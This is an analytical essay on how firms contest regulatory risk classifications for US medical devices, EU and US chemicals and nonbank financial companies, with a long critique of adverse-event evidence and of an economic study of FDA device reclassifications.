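# How firms contest risk classification, and what their evidence shows

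## How products are sorted by risk and who has to prove what

In risk classification, an authority sorts products or companies into legal categories, called risk classes, and sets a different amount of proof and oversight for each. Regulators use it for medical devices, chemicals and large financial companies, and the EU AI Act extends it to general-purpose AI models. A firm in a strict class can usually argue that it belongs in a lower one. A decision that moves a product type or firm between classes is called a reclassification. Because firms hold most of the relevant evidence, these decisions depend heavily on what the law requires them to produce and on who loses when the evidence is limited.

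### What a risk class costs

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Congress set up the scheme in 1976, after faulty pacemakers and the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, harmed patients (Judge Ginsburg, *Contact Lens Mfrs. Ass'n v. Food & Drug Admin*, 1985). Class I devices need only general controls, such as the rules against misbranding and adulteration, and in most cases the maker just registers its facility. Class II adds special controls, which are requirements written for one device type, such as performance standards, patient registries and follow-up studies after sale. Most class II devices reach the market through premarket notification, known as 510(k), in which the firm compares its product with one already on sale. Class III devices need premarket approval, in which the FDA examines evidence on the individual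 product, generally including clinical trials, before anyone may sell it.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, an economic study of devices that the FDA moved to lower classes, gives average costs of $24 million for the class II route and $75 million for class III. Both figures come from a dated survey, reported in *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010), of 204 companies, most of them at an early stage. Device-industry and venture-capital associations supported the survey. The companies reported their own spending and counted everything they regarded as dependent on or related to the FDA. Their total development costs averaged $31 million for class II and $94 million for class III. A careful firm would have paid for some of the testing included in these figures anyway, so the $51 million gap is a poor estimate of what a particular firm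 would save in a lower class, though the lower class almost certainly costs less.

Time also matters, especially to a start-up that depends on investors' money. In the same survey, class III approval took an average of 54 months from first contact with the FDA. Class II clearance took 10 months from filing, or 31 months from first contact for firms that had discussed a clinical study with the agency beforehand.

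In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many injury claims under state law. Class I devices have no such protection, which Rogers treats as a real drawback for a firm of moving a device to a lower class.

### Burdens, standards and presumptions

Lawyers split "the burden of proof" into two duties that can fall on different parties. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence on a question. For example, an FDA order (Federal Register, 1995) required makers of 31 kinds of class III device to summarize all the safety data known to them, including adverse data. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the question unsettled. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries this burden, so an undecided jury must acquit.

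The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the decision-maker may accept a claim. An American civil court normally requires a claim to be more likely true than not, while the FDA requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the decision-maker must draw from a simple fact unless the firm shows otherwise. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a model trained with more than a set amount of computation is presumed to belong in the Act's stricter class.

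In the early 1980s the General Medical Company asked the FDA to move its Drionic device from class III to class I. The device passed a weak electric current through wet felt pads to reduce sweating, and the company wanted to sell it over the counter. Its main evidence was a study of 169 people that counted each treated part of the body as a case, for a total of 225 cases. Only 60 cases remained under observation after six weeks, and the study included no explanation of how they were chosen. Almost 90 percent of those 60 had shown some reduction in sweating at two weeks. Across 1,946 treatments there were 72 complaints, mostly of tingling, burning or mild irritation.

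On its face, that is a decent record. The FDA objected that people whom the device had failed or hurt were the most likely to drop out, so results from the remaining 60 would make the device look better than it was. Some patients treated on one side of the body had also sweated less on the other, which might have been a real effect on the nervous system or a placebo effect. In *General Medical Company v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, the court (Judge McGowan, 1985) upheld the FDA because the company carried the burden of proof and had not dispelled the agency's reasonable doubts. The court did not find that the device was dangerous or useless. If the FDA had carried the burden, it would have needed to show what happened to the missing cases, and it had no data on them either, so the company would probably have won on the same evidence.

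The company had to persuade the FDA that the device was safe and effective. In court, it had the harder task of showing that the FDA's findings lacked substantial evidence or that its reading of the statute was impermissible. McGowan deferred to the agency's reading, as was then customary under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, so a court today would interpret the statute for itself, but judges still defer heavily to the agency on the facts.

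### Devices: strict until someone shows otherwise

The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* puts a device in class III if it meets two conditions. Too little must be known to determine that general or special controls would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and the device must support life, matter substantially to health, or present "a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury". According to the House committee report that McGowan quotes, a "potential" risk need only be foreseeable, and selling a device without sufficient testing is reason enough to find one.

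Any type of device that was not on the market before May 28, 1976 goes into class III automatically, whatever its actual risk, unless the firm shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device in a lower class (discussed in its own section below). There are three other ways for a device to reach a lower class.

The De Novo route, under section 513(f)(2) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is for novel devices with no suitable existing device to compare them to. Since 2012 a firm has been able to apply directly, without first filing a 510(k) and having it rejected. If the firm recommends class II, it must draft the special controls and explain how they would provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA has 120 days by statute to classify the device, and can decline the request if it determines that the device is not of low to moderate risk.

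A manufacturer or importer can petition under section 513(f)(3) to reclassify a new type of device that was placed in class III by default. The FDA may send the petition to an expert panel and must decide within 210 days. For implants and life-supporting devices, it must deny the petition unless it determines that class III is unnecessary, so any remaining doubt counts against the petitioner.

Section 513(e) covers device types that already have a classification. Any interested person with new information may petition under it. The FDA must then publish a proposed order with a summary of the evidence, hold a panel meeting and consider public comments. The agency can also use this procedure on its own initiative, and it can move a type to a higher or lower class. According to the FDA's *Reclassification* page, moving a type up to class III requires evidence that general and special controls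 together are not sufficient, and moving it down to class II requires evidence that they are.

The same page lists 43 reclassifications from 2013 to 2025, 33 of them downward and 10 upward. There were fewer separate disputes than this, because the list counts variants of a product individually (four of the ten upward moves are types of blood lancet). It also includes both reclassifications the agency initiated and those that began with a petition.

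In FDA's *Denial of Request for Change in Classification of Impedance Plethysmograph* (2007), the agency accepts that a fresh evaluation of old data can qualify as "new information", for instance when medical science has changed, but the material must still be valid scientific evidence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines such evidence broadly, to include controlled and partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. Isolated case reports, random experience, reports with too little detail to evaluate and unsubstantiated opinions do not count toward showing safety, though they may help identify a device whose safety is questionable. This difference seems right for a screening rule, since a single bad outcome can reveal a fault that a single good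 outcome does little to rule out.

In 2007 the FDA denied a petition from Life Measurement Inc. to move two body-composition analyzers, the BOD POD and the PEA POD, from class II to class I. The company's data covered only the BOD POD. The FDA considered the PEA POD, which is for newborns and infants, the more critical device because a baby, unlike an adult, cannot stop the measurement. The company supplied no published safety studies, no information on adverse events and no figures for time in use, and the FDA called all of its evidence anecdotal. The FDA found only that the company had not proved its case, which is much weaker than finding that the devices needed class II controls.

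Two further rules weaken a firm's incentive to petition for reclassification. The evidence must be public, so trade secrets and the contents of a pending approval application cannot be used. And when the FDA reclassifies one device, it reclassifies every equivalent device of the same type. A firm that has paid for trials must disclose them to use them, and its competitors then get the lower class for free. Rogers reports that the FDA moved certain contact lenses to a lower class in 1994, and that this took nearly a decade largely because the agency had relied on manufacturers' proprietary data.

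Delays in classification hurt makers of new device types more than makers of old ones. A new type remains in class III until an order reclassifying it takes effect, and until then the firm cannot sell it without premarket approval. A class III device from before 1976, or an equivalent of one, could stay on sale through the 510(k) route until the FDA formally called for approval applications. According to the Federal Register, the agency had still not started that process for 116 such device types in 1995, nineteen years after the statute. The delay did not hurt the makers of those devices, which is presumably why Congress had told the FDA in 1990 to order them to submit data.

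### Chemicals: hazard in Europe, several lists in America

Chemical law also distinguishes between hazard and exposure, and risk depends on both. A hazard is a thing's capacity to cause harm, regardless of exposure. Concentrated acid, for example, is corrosive even in a sealed drum. Exposure is how much contact people or systems have with the hazard, so a worker who handles only the sealed drum has almost none.

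The EU regulation on classification, labelling and packaging classifies substances by hazard. The European Commission's *Classification and labelling* page describes this as an assessment of a substance's intrinsic properties and their potential to cause harm. Companies classify most substances themselves. For some, especially those that may cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm, the EU sets a single harmonised classification, listed in Annex VI of the regulation, that suppliers must use.

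The Committee for Risk Assessment at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) gives an opinion on a proposal for a harmonised entry, and the Commission takes the final decision, according to ECHA's *Harmonisation of Classification and Labelling* (2023). Revisions follow the same steps. A company with new information that might change an existing entry submits a proposal to the authority of a member state where it sells the substance. In Great Britain, which kept its own version of the rules after leaving the EU, the company submits directly to the national agency, under a provision headed *Establishing mandatory classification of substances*. In both systems the company has a duty as well as a right to submit the proposal, even if the information points to a stricter class.

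The other route in the EU is an action for annulment before the General Court. Bringing the action does not suspend the classification, but the court can order a suspension separately.

Under this test, proof that nobody ever inhales a company's powder does not affect the powder's class. Companies can partly get around this by relying on differences in physical form. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008* (2024) lets them classify forms of a substance differently when the science warrants it, but only in their own classifications. A harmonised entry that isn't limited to particular forms covers all of them, so a firm that wants a different class for one form has to get the entry changed.

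American law has no single equivalent. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps several lists, each with its own petition process and its own rule for what happens when the evidence is uncertain.

A facility can petition to have its waste removed from the hazardous waste list, a process known as delisting. The petitioner must show that the waste does not meet the criteria for which the EPA listed it, using at least four representative samples taken over enough time to capture how the waste varies. The EPA must also consider other constituents that could make the waste hazardous, so testing only for the listed chemical is not enough. The listing criteria include how readily the constituents move through the environment and how people might plausibly mismanage the waste, so they cover exposure as well as hazard. A successful petition applies only to that facility's waste.

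To remove a substance from the Clean Air Act's list of hazardous air pollutants, a petitioner must show that there are adequate data to determine that the substance may not reasonably be anticipated to harm health or the environment. The EPA may delete a chemical from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of industrial releases, if it finds insufficient evidence that the chemical meets any of the listing criteria. A lack of data on a poorly studied chemical therefore keeps it on the first list but is a ground for removing it from the second.

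### Finance: the regulator has to move first

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) is a body of US financial regulators, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, that Congress created in 2010 after the financial crisis. It can designate a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve and stricter prudential standards. It may do so if distress at the company, or the company's size, interconnections or mix of activities, "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States".

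A company is outside this class by default. The Council can designate it only by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. Before doing so, the Council must send written notice with its reasons, and the company then has 30 days to request a hearing, except in emergencies. After a final decision, the company has 30 days to sue, and the court reviews only whether the designation was arbitrary and capricious.

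Unlike the FDA with a new device, the Council carries the burden of proof at the start, but the standard is low because "could pose a threat" does not require it to show that failure is likely. The statute lists factors to consider, including leverage and links to other large firms. It does not restrict evidence the way device law does, so a company can submit its own loss models.

The Council must re-evaluate every designation at least once a year and rescind it if the company no longer meets the test. The company can submit material for each review, so it can regularly argue that it has changed. Device and chemical law have no close equivalent, so under those laws somebody has to start a new proceeding.

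| | US medical devices | EU chemicals | US chemical and waste lists | US nonbank finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default class | Class III for a new type with no equivalent in a lower class | No official class; suppliers classify the substance themselves | Unlisted until the EPA or Congress lists it; then listed until removed | Outside Federal Reserve supervision |
| Burden of production | The petitioner; the FDA can also order firms to supply data | Whoever proposes an entry or a revision; firms must submit new information | The petitioner | The Council gives its reasons, then the company answers |
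| Burden of persuasion | The petitioner for a lower class; the FDA when it proposes a higher one | Whoever proposes the entry or revision; in court, the challenger | The petitioner for waste and air pollutants; for the Toxics Release Inventory, insufficient evidence favors removal | The Council for designation; in court, the company |
| Admissible evidence | Valid scientific evidence, publicly available | Data on intrinsic properties, including toxicity tests and human evidence | Representative samples for waste; health and environmental data for substances | Any risk-related information |
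| While the challenge is pending | The current class stays in force; a new class III type needs premarket approval before sale | The entry applies unless a court suspends it | The substance or waste stays listed | No supervision before the final vote; after it, supervision continues unless a court or the Council lifts it |

### Four claims that sound alike

"Our product is low-risk" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

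A firm may claim that the hazard is absent, for example that its waste does not contain the listed constituent or that its substance does not cause tumors. Laboratory tests provide direct evidence on this claim, which is almost the only claim about the substance that counts in EU chemical classification.

A firm may concede the hazard but claim that exposure is low. A financial company argues this way when it says that other institutions would lose little if it failed. This claim depends on who is in contact with the hazard and how much, which a toxicity test does not measure.

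A firm may instead claim that controls are enough, as a device firm does when it asks for class II. The device can still hurt people, so the firm has to show that performance standards, warnings or monitoring keep the risk within bounds, and that somebody will maintain these controls.

Finally, the firm may claim that the regulator erred by misreading a study, applying the wrong criterion or skipping a required step. A firm can win this way without offering its own safety evidence. Winning removes the classification or sends it back to the regulator, but does not establish whether the product is dangerous.

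Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from evidence that fits several of the claims at once. If a device has generated few injury reports, it may be harmless, few people may use it, trained staff may be catching its faults, or injuries may be going unreported. The first three explanations would each support a different claim, and the fourth would support none. The claims also differ in how long they stay true. A substance that does not cause cancer will not start causing it when sales double, but a claim of low exposure may well be false by then, and a claim about controls holds only while someone maintains the controls.

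## Records of use: adverse events before and after reclassification

A firm that wants a lower risk class can point out that people have used its product for years and few have reported harm. This evidence costs little to gather because the use has already happened, and it covers ordinary patients and doctors, whom clinical trials often leave out. But it can be very weak, because regulators have to rely on reports of injuries and rarely know how many people used the product without trouble.

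### From injuries to reports

The FDA collects adverse event reports on devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which held about 9.7 million reports when Rogers used it to study reclassification. In one report, a spinal fusion implant broke inside the patient, surgeons operated again, and a representative retrieved the device. The report does not give a cause or indicate how many other people had the same implant.

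The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

*reports = uses × injuries per use × share of injuries that someone reports*

A firm's low report count does not establish that its device has a low injury rate per use, which is what the firm wants the regulator to conclude. The count also depends on the number of uses and the share of injuries reported. Five reports a year could come from 1,000 uses, with one injury in every 200 and complete reporting, or from a million uses, with one injury in every 20,000 and only a tenth of injuries reported. The injury rate per use is a hundred times lower in the second case.

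A device can have no recorded injuries and still be risky. If the true rate were 3 injuries per 1,000 uses, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 1,000 uses, so a clean record of that length can't comfortably rule out that rate. If people report only one injury in ten, the same record can't rule out 30 per 1,000 either.

Rogers notes that the FDA warns against using the counts to measure safety, because use is unknown, reporting is incomplete and nobody verifies the reports. Manufacturers must report serious events and face criminal penalties for hiding them, but much other reporting is voluntary. The database also added sources over time. According to Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a set of slides on an earlier version of Rogers's study, it added reports from hospitals and other facilities in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993,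 and from manufacturers only in 1996. A device's count could therefore jump in 1996 even if the device hadn't changed.

Some harms also appear late. Even a complete and honest record of a product's first four years will miss an injury that takes five years to develop. Clinical trials before sale also miss late harms, and usually miss more of them because they are shorter. *Contact Lenses*, a history by the regulatory consultant Gleason, describes irritation and toxicity from two preservatives in lens solutions, thimerosal and chlorhexidine. Eye doctors discovered all of these complications in their practices, after the FDA had approved the products.

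### Contact lenses

Hard contact lenses made of PMMA, a plastic, went on sale in the United States in the early 1950s. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Contact Lens Mfrs. Ass'n v. Food & Drug Admin* (1985), the public's experience with them before the 1976 device law was broad and "substantially injury-free". For that reason the FDA had not treated them as new drugs, and they remained unclassified while the agency decided which class to put them in. In 1982 it proposed class II. A record of use was therefore effective evidence for the oldest type of lens, though it helped that the record predated the law.

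Newer lenses were regulated more strictly. The FDA approved the first soft lens in 1971. In September 1975 it announced that it would regard all lenses as new drugs unless they were made almost entirely of PMMA. The agency worried that an untested plastic could seriously damage the eye, that users might be unable to care for the lenses, and that complicated manufacturing could go wrong. Eight months later Congress passed the device law, which put anything the FDA had declared a new drug straight into class III.

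Rigid gas-permeable lenses let oxygen through to the cornea and still give the sharp vision of a hard lens. Nearly a million Americans wore them in 1982, when the FDA proposed moving them to class I. The FDA withdrew the proposal in December 1983. The publicly available data on safety and effectiveness were inadequate, according to *The Role of Federal Policy*, a chapter of a 1984 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

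The Contact Lens Manufacturers Association sued, telling the court that "something has gone very wrong here". The association complained that the FDA was now disparaging studies the agency had earlier praised, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Contact Lens Manufacturers Association v. Food and Drug Administration*. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the FDA in July 1985. It attributed the manufacturers' troubles to an intricate statute and the broad discretion Congress had given the FDA, and found that the agency had used that discretion permissibly.

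The figure of a million wearers measures use, and there was no public account of what had happened to those people's eyes. Much of that information existed, but larger manufacturers had carried out almost all the clinical studies of contact lenses and owned the results, so no other firm could use them in an application without permission. According to the chapter, drugs were different because independent researchers published a large clinical literature on them that small firms could cite.

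The firms that held the data had little reason to release it. The association estimated that approval cost $750,000 to $1 million on top of development. *The Role of Federal Policy* observes that once a company had paid that, it had an interest in keeping the barrier high for everyone else. *Producers of Contact Lenses*, another chapter of the same study, reports that one firm made nearly all of the leading type of gas-permeable lens, which outsold the other type by four pairs to one. The chapter on federal policy treats opposition from approved firms as a smaller cause of the delay than the complexity of the law. That seems fair, but the two worked together, since the law's insistence on public evidence made private data an effective barrier.

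Small firms, some with large sales, could have built their own record. They sold lenses under an exemption meant for clinical investigations, which at first set a minimum number of cases but no maximum. Keeping full case files on every customer could wipe out the profit, so these firms had a strong incentive not to. Many hoped to keep selling indefinitely, or at least until the FDA moved the lenses to a lower class and results no longer mattered. Much of the real-world use that could have supported reclassification therefore left no usable record.

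In 1981, the FDA first approved extended-wear contact lenses, which people keep in while they sleep, but the first reports of complications came in late 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *7-Day Limit for Wearing Contact Lenses Urged by FDA*. A manufacturer petitioning in the summer of 1985 could have cited four years of sales with no sign of the problem. In a letter to eye-care practitioners, the FDA (1989) said it was asking manufacturers to recommend 1 to 7 days of continuous wear and to strengthen their warnings about ulcerative keratitis, an open sore on the cornea. Labels had allowed 30 days, according to Gleason.

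Congress broke the deadlock over daily-wear lenses in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 by changing the default classification. The FDA had to move the lenses to class II unless it published a finding by November 28, 1993, that they met the criteria for class III. It published no such finding by the deadline, and its reclassification order, *Medical Devices; Reclassification of the Daily Wear Soft and Daily Wear Nonhydrophilic* (1994), took effect on March 4, 1994. The order covered both soft and rigid gas-permeable daily-wear lenses. Extended-wear lenses stayed in class III.

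The agency said it believed that special controls could ensure the safety of daily-wear lenses, but the order contains no injury rates or study results. In 1983, the lack of public data had kept gas-permeable lenses in class III. Ten years later, the new rule allowed the agency to move them out of class III without such data.

Rogers blames the long delay on manufacturers' proprietary data and concludes that action came when it did because the evidence had matured. The confidential data do explain the decade of inaction, but the statutory deadline better explains the timing of the eventual action.

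In the new class, an applicant now had to show that its lens was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, using chemical, toxicological and microbiological tests. It needed clinical data only if those tests revealed new characteristics. The FDA considered trials of daily-wear lenses to pose no significant risk, but trials of extended-wear lenses still needed the agency's own approval. Gleason writes that several smaller manufacturers then brought out products they most likely could not have afforded to take through class III.

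The FDA then proposed to lower the class of lens-care products. In 1996 Charles Kyper, who had run reclassification at the agency's device center, objected. According to The Gray Sheet's *Scientific basis for contact lens accessory downclassification questioned by ex-FDAer Charles Kyper*, he complained that the proposal neither summarized nor listed the supporting safety information, so nobody could challenge it. A similar objection had defeated the gas-permeable proposal in 1983, but this one was directed at the regulator. The agency completed the change in *Ophthalmic Devices* (1997).

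Around 2006, health investigators began to receive more reports of Acanthamoeba keratitis, an eye infection caused by an amoeba. According to a speaker in the FTC's *The Contact Lens Rule and the Evolving Contact Lens*, a study comparing patients with uninfected people identified one multipurpose solution as the main risk factor, and the manufacturer recalled it. The speaker said that infections did not return to their earlier level, and that a further study in 2011 found no link to any particular solution. This account does not connect the outbreak to the 1997 reclassification, but it does show that a rise in reports is not enough to identify a cause. Investigators needed the comparison with uninfected people to find the product, and the product explained only part of the problem.

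### Petitions that went nowhere

Firms kept asking for lower risk classes on their own behalf, and many of these requests failed. Life Measurement's petition for its body-composition analyzers, described above, is the clearest example of a weak record of use.

Metal-on-metal hips are artificial joints in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. According to the FDA's petition log, S. Maher asked the agency on September 30, 2005, to move them from class III to class II, an easier regulatory route for the whole type. A month later, Wright Medical Technology asked the agency to refuse approval to the Birmingham Hip Resurfacing System, a metal-on-metal product from its competitor Smith & Nephew. The log's last dates for the two requests are June 29 and May 9, 2006, respectively, and the hips stayed in class III.

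Metal-on-metal hips were in class III, the highest-risk class, but manufacturers could still sell new versions through the 510(k) route because the hips predated the 1976 law and the FDA had not yet called for approval applications. DePuy sold its ASR hip in the United States this way. It recalled the product worldwide in August 2010, after data from the joint registry for England and Wales showed that surgeons had replaced about one in eight within five years. The FDA did not require premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips until 2016.

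A joint registry records every operation as well as every replacement, so it supplies the count of uses that MAUDE lacks. It also follows patients for years, long enough to detect parts that fail by wearing out. A count of injury reports on the newest designs in 2005 would have been too early to show many of these failures.

Noninvasive bone growth stimulators are worn outside the body and apply an electrical or magnetic field or ultrasound to help a fracture or spinal fusion heal. RS Medical petitioned on March 30, 2005, to move them from class III to class II, and the log's last date for the request is April 2, 2007. The devices were still in class III when the FDA took up the question again in 2020.

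Few injury reports would be unsurprising for a bone growth stimulator even if it had no effect. Its most likely failure is a bone that doesn't heal, and some bones don't heal anyway, so patients and doctors have little reason to blame the device or file a report. The firm also has to show that the device works. A low number of adverse event reports is almost no evidence of that, because only a comparison with untreated patients can show whether the device helps.

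### How the FDA picked devices to release

The FDA has also used injury records for its own purposes. In 1996 and 1998 it dropped the 510(k) requirement for many class II device types, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, in effect moving them to class I. Rogers describes how the agency chose these device types.

For the 1996 group the agency wanted to free its reviewers for riskier products. It ranked device types with an internal tool, the Device Priority Model, which combined the frequency of deaths, serious injuries and less serious injuries with expected use, health benefit and effectiveness. It did not publish the exact scores, so Rogers built a proxy from average annual counts in the injury reports:

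*proxy score = 0.38 × deaths + 0.30 × serious injuries + 0.12 × less serious injuries*

A device type with 1 death, 10 serious injuries and 50 less serious injuries a year scores 0.38 + 3.00 + 6.00 = 9.38. Nearly two thirds of that comes from the less serious injuries. The weights are fairly close together, so four less serious injuries add more to the score (0.48) than one death does (0.38).

The proxy has no term for use. Here are two invented devices with the same injuries:

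| | Rarely used device | Widely used device |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a year | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Serious injuries | 10 | 10 |
| Less serious injuries | 50 | 50 |
| Proxy score | 9.38 | 9.38 |
| Serious injuries per million uses | 1,000 | 1 |

The FDA's own model took use into account by lowering the scores of less-used devices. This makes sense for deciding where reviewers should spend their time, because a dangerous device that hardly anyone uses causes little total harm. But it is a bad way to measure the danger to the person using the device. Rare use makes a product look safer both because few uses produce few injuries and because the adjustment lowers its score. A firm therefore could not use a low score to prove that its device poses little risk to each user.

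The 1998 group followed a 1997 statute that required the FDA to list class II devices that no longer needed review. The agency combined its internal scores with four criteria: no deaths had been reported in the preceding years, the characteristics that make the device safe and effective were well understood, any change to the device would be easy for users to notice or unlikely to increase risk, and modifications were unlikely to create a new type of device.

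Only the criterion on deaths concerns the record of use. All such records describe versions people have already used, but a lower class also covers versions that nobody has made yet. The last two criteria address this gap. Hospital beds probably meet them, since a nurse will notice if a new bed doesn't go up and down, but a blood test with a subtly worse chemical reagent might not.

### What happened after devices moved down

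In the December 2025 version of his study, Rogers tries to measure the effects of reclassification using a method called difference-in-differences. Patents, sales and injury reports were rising for most devices anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. He therefore takes the change in each measure for a reclassified device type, subtracts the change over the same years for similar types that were not reclassified, and attributes the remainder to reclassification. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. That can't be proved, but he finds no sign that they were diverging beforehand.

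He repeats the comparison with three control groups. The first contains the never-reclassified types whose averages over the preceding five years were closest to those of the reclassified types. The second contains devices for similar ailments with comparable risks; for daily-wear lenses, he uses extended-wear lenses. The third contains types that the FDA reclassified only after the study period and presumably also regarded as near the borderline.

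The study focuses on twelve moves from class III to class II, including those of the two daily-wear lens types, digital mammography systems, kidney-stone lithotripters, spinal fusion implants and artificial blood vessels. The table gives the main estimates per device type per year. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| | Average before | Change vs. matched controls | Change vs. similar devices | Change vs. later-reclassified devices |
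|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.25 | +11.62* | +24.93* | +23.46* |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00* | +3.20* | +3.05* |
| First-time firms submitting | 0.07 | +0.42* | +0.45* | +0.44* |
| Hospitalizations | 0.25 | +2.97* | +3.07 | +2.86 |
| Life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.67 | +0.89 | −0.61 |
| Deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | +1.08 | +0.33 |

The effects on innovation and entry are large and hold up in all three comparisons. Rogers reports a 600 percent increase in the rate of new firms entering, from a very low base of about one every fourteen years to one every two. Submissions rose most among firms with little FDA experience, by around 850 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the most experienced quarter of firms. This is what one would expect if the old class had mainly kept out firms that didn't know the system. Patents filed after the change also received more citations.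 The prices of procedures that use these devices barely changed.

Rogers's abstract states that severe adverse events do not increase, but his figures do not fully support that claim for moves from class III to class II. Reported hospitalizations rose by about three a year from a base of one every four years. The estimate is nearly the same against all three control groups, but it loses statistical significance against two of them because those comparisons are less precise. When Rogers reruns the analysis with a different statistical method, the increase is significant against all three. In earlier slides, he wrote in a heading that such moves "may decrease" product safety.

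These results don't show that the devices became more dangerous to use, because the counts are raw totals. A type with four times as many new products each year probably had many more patients too. Rogers wanted to divide injuries by procedures, but he could link only 3 of the 12 types to insurance claims, too few for the calculation. So reported hospitalizations probably rose, but the rate per patient could have risen or fallen. The best study of the subject therefore lacks a count of uses, just as a firm's petition does.

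In his rough cost-benefit table, Rogers counts 1.08 extra deaths a year for each move to class II, valued at $10 million each, against $32 million in benefits from new patents, which leaves about $21 million. The margin of error on the deaths includes zero. His text gives a figure of roughly $53 million per device type, which matches his calculation for moves from class II to class I, where he counts fewer deaths as a further benefit. The method counts a fifth of the market value of new patents as a gain to society. Fiedler also questions this side of the calculation, asking whether a fifth is the right share and where the method accounts for the cost of the research.

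### Fewer injuries after review ended

By contrast, hospitalizations fell after devices moved from class II to class I in 1996 and 1998. The drop was 1.77 a year relative to matched controls, 1.12 relative to similar devices and 3.39 relative to devices reclassified later, although the last estimate is only marginally significant. Deaths and life-threatening events also fell, but the statistical evidence for those declines is weaker. Rogers estimates that hospitalizations were 61 to 71 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Prices of the related procedures fell by about 27 percent (0.32 on a logarithmic scale).

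The average before these moves was only 0.14 hospitalizations a year, so it could not have fallen by more than that. The estimate must therefore mean that reports on the control devices rose sharply while reports on the released devices did not rise as much.

Fiedler's main criticism is that the study may have attributed to deregulation a difference between device types that already existed. Manufacturers' reports entered the database in 1996, just as the FDA released the first group of devices. Before then, the database was missing most reports on every device type, so two types could look alike even if they differed. The difference might have become visible only when the manufacturers' reports arrived. The flat trends before 1996 are weak evidence against this if the database held so few reports.

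Fiedler suggested restricting the analysis to kinds of report that the database had covered consistently. Rogers now does something close to this, and finds that serious events also fall when he leaves out manufacturers' reports. They also fall when he divides injuries by procedures, which he can do for 15 of the 56 device types the FDA released after 1996. Product recalls are a useful further check because companies can't easily hide them and they don't depend on MAUDE. From about seven years after the change, the released devices had around half a recall fewer per type each year, roughly half the average for the controls.

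These checks make it less likely that the result is purely an artifact of the database. They aren't conclusive, because the recall data begin only in 2000 and nobody can check whether the two groups had similar recall rates before the change. It is reasonable to believe that releasing these devices did no great harm, but the claim that it made them much safer needs more support.

Rogers's leading explanation for why less regulation would mean fewer injuries is that it exposed makers to lawsuits. In the 1990s, many courts treated FDA clearance of a class II device as protecting its maker from injury claims under state law. A move to class I removed that protection and gave the maker more reason to prevent injuries. Two findings support this explanation. First, safety improved most at large firms, which have assets to lose, whereas a small firm can avoid paying a huge judgment by going bankrupt.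 Second, when the FDA released more than 200 further class II types in 2015, most of which were already open to lawsuits, serious events did not change significantly.

*Medtronic v. Lohr*, also decided in 1996, complicates this account. The Supreme Court's ruling weakened protection from lawsuits for class II devices in general, whether or not the FDA had reclassified them. The reclassified devices would therefore have faced some of the extra legal pressure anyway, and the 1998 group had lost much of its protection before it changed class. If lawsuits did make these products safer, the ruling may have contributed as much as the reclassification.

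Age is the other explanation. The longer a type of device has been around, the more its makers know about how it fails, and the less an examination before sale should add. Rogers dates each type from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission, whichever came first, and plots the estimated safety effect of reclassification against age. He measures safety here by the share of reported events that were serious. The fitted line predicts an improvement for types older than about 30 years that move from class III to class II, and for types older than about 63 years that move from class II to class I. More than 80 percent of current class III types are older than 30, and a quarter of class II types are older than 63.

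Turning these ages into rules would be a mistake. The 30-year figure is based on only 25 device types. The line behind the 63-year figure is almost flat, with the predicted share of serious events changing by about 0.3 of a percentage point for every ten years of age. A small error in the slope would therefore move the crossing point by decades. The share of serious events is also an ambiguous measure, because it falls if people start reporting more trivial problems. The general idea that a long history makes review before sale less valuable is more convincing than either number.

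### What the results cover

The FDA selected these devices because it already thought them relatively safe. Rogers accepts that his estimates apply only to lower-risk types within each class, and none of the devices in either group sustains life. Fiedler doubts that the class III results apply to other class III devices, which have very different profiles. He has some of the same doubt about class II, and asks why the "matched" devices were in a different class to begin with. If the FDA had a good reason that the injury counts don't capture, the match is weaker than it looks. The results therefore don't show that the FDA could safely move all of the 80 percent of class III types that have passed the 30-year mark.

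Rogers excludes from his main analysis 17 device types that moved to class II after a petition, among them sutures, bone cement and a stair-climbing wheelchair. This is his most important exclusion for understanding how firms contest classification. He has good reason for it, because patent filings for these types jumped in the year of the announcement. The jump suggests that firms petition when they have something ready to sell, which would inflate the apparent effect of reclassification. Some petitioned types appear in the analysis of age, where their safety results do not differ detectably from those of the types that the FDA moved on its own initiative, but with 25 types in total, only a large difference would have been detectable.

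The two groups are also less distinct than their labels suggest. Rogers counts digital mammography as an FDA initiative announced in 2010, but the FDA's log shows that the manufacturer Planmed petitioned for that change in December 2005. CooperSurgical petitioned in October 2005 over its bone sonometer, an ultrasound device for measuring bone, and the FDA announced the reclassification of these devices in 2008. The FDA reclassified tests for tacrolimus, a transplant drug, after a petition about a closely related test. These three cases and the two lens types, which the FDA reclassified under orders from Congress after years of pressure from manufacturers, make up five of the twelve.

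## Similarity to products already cleared

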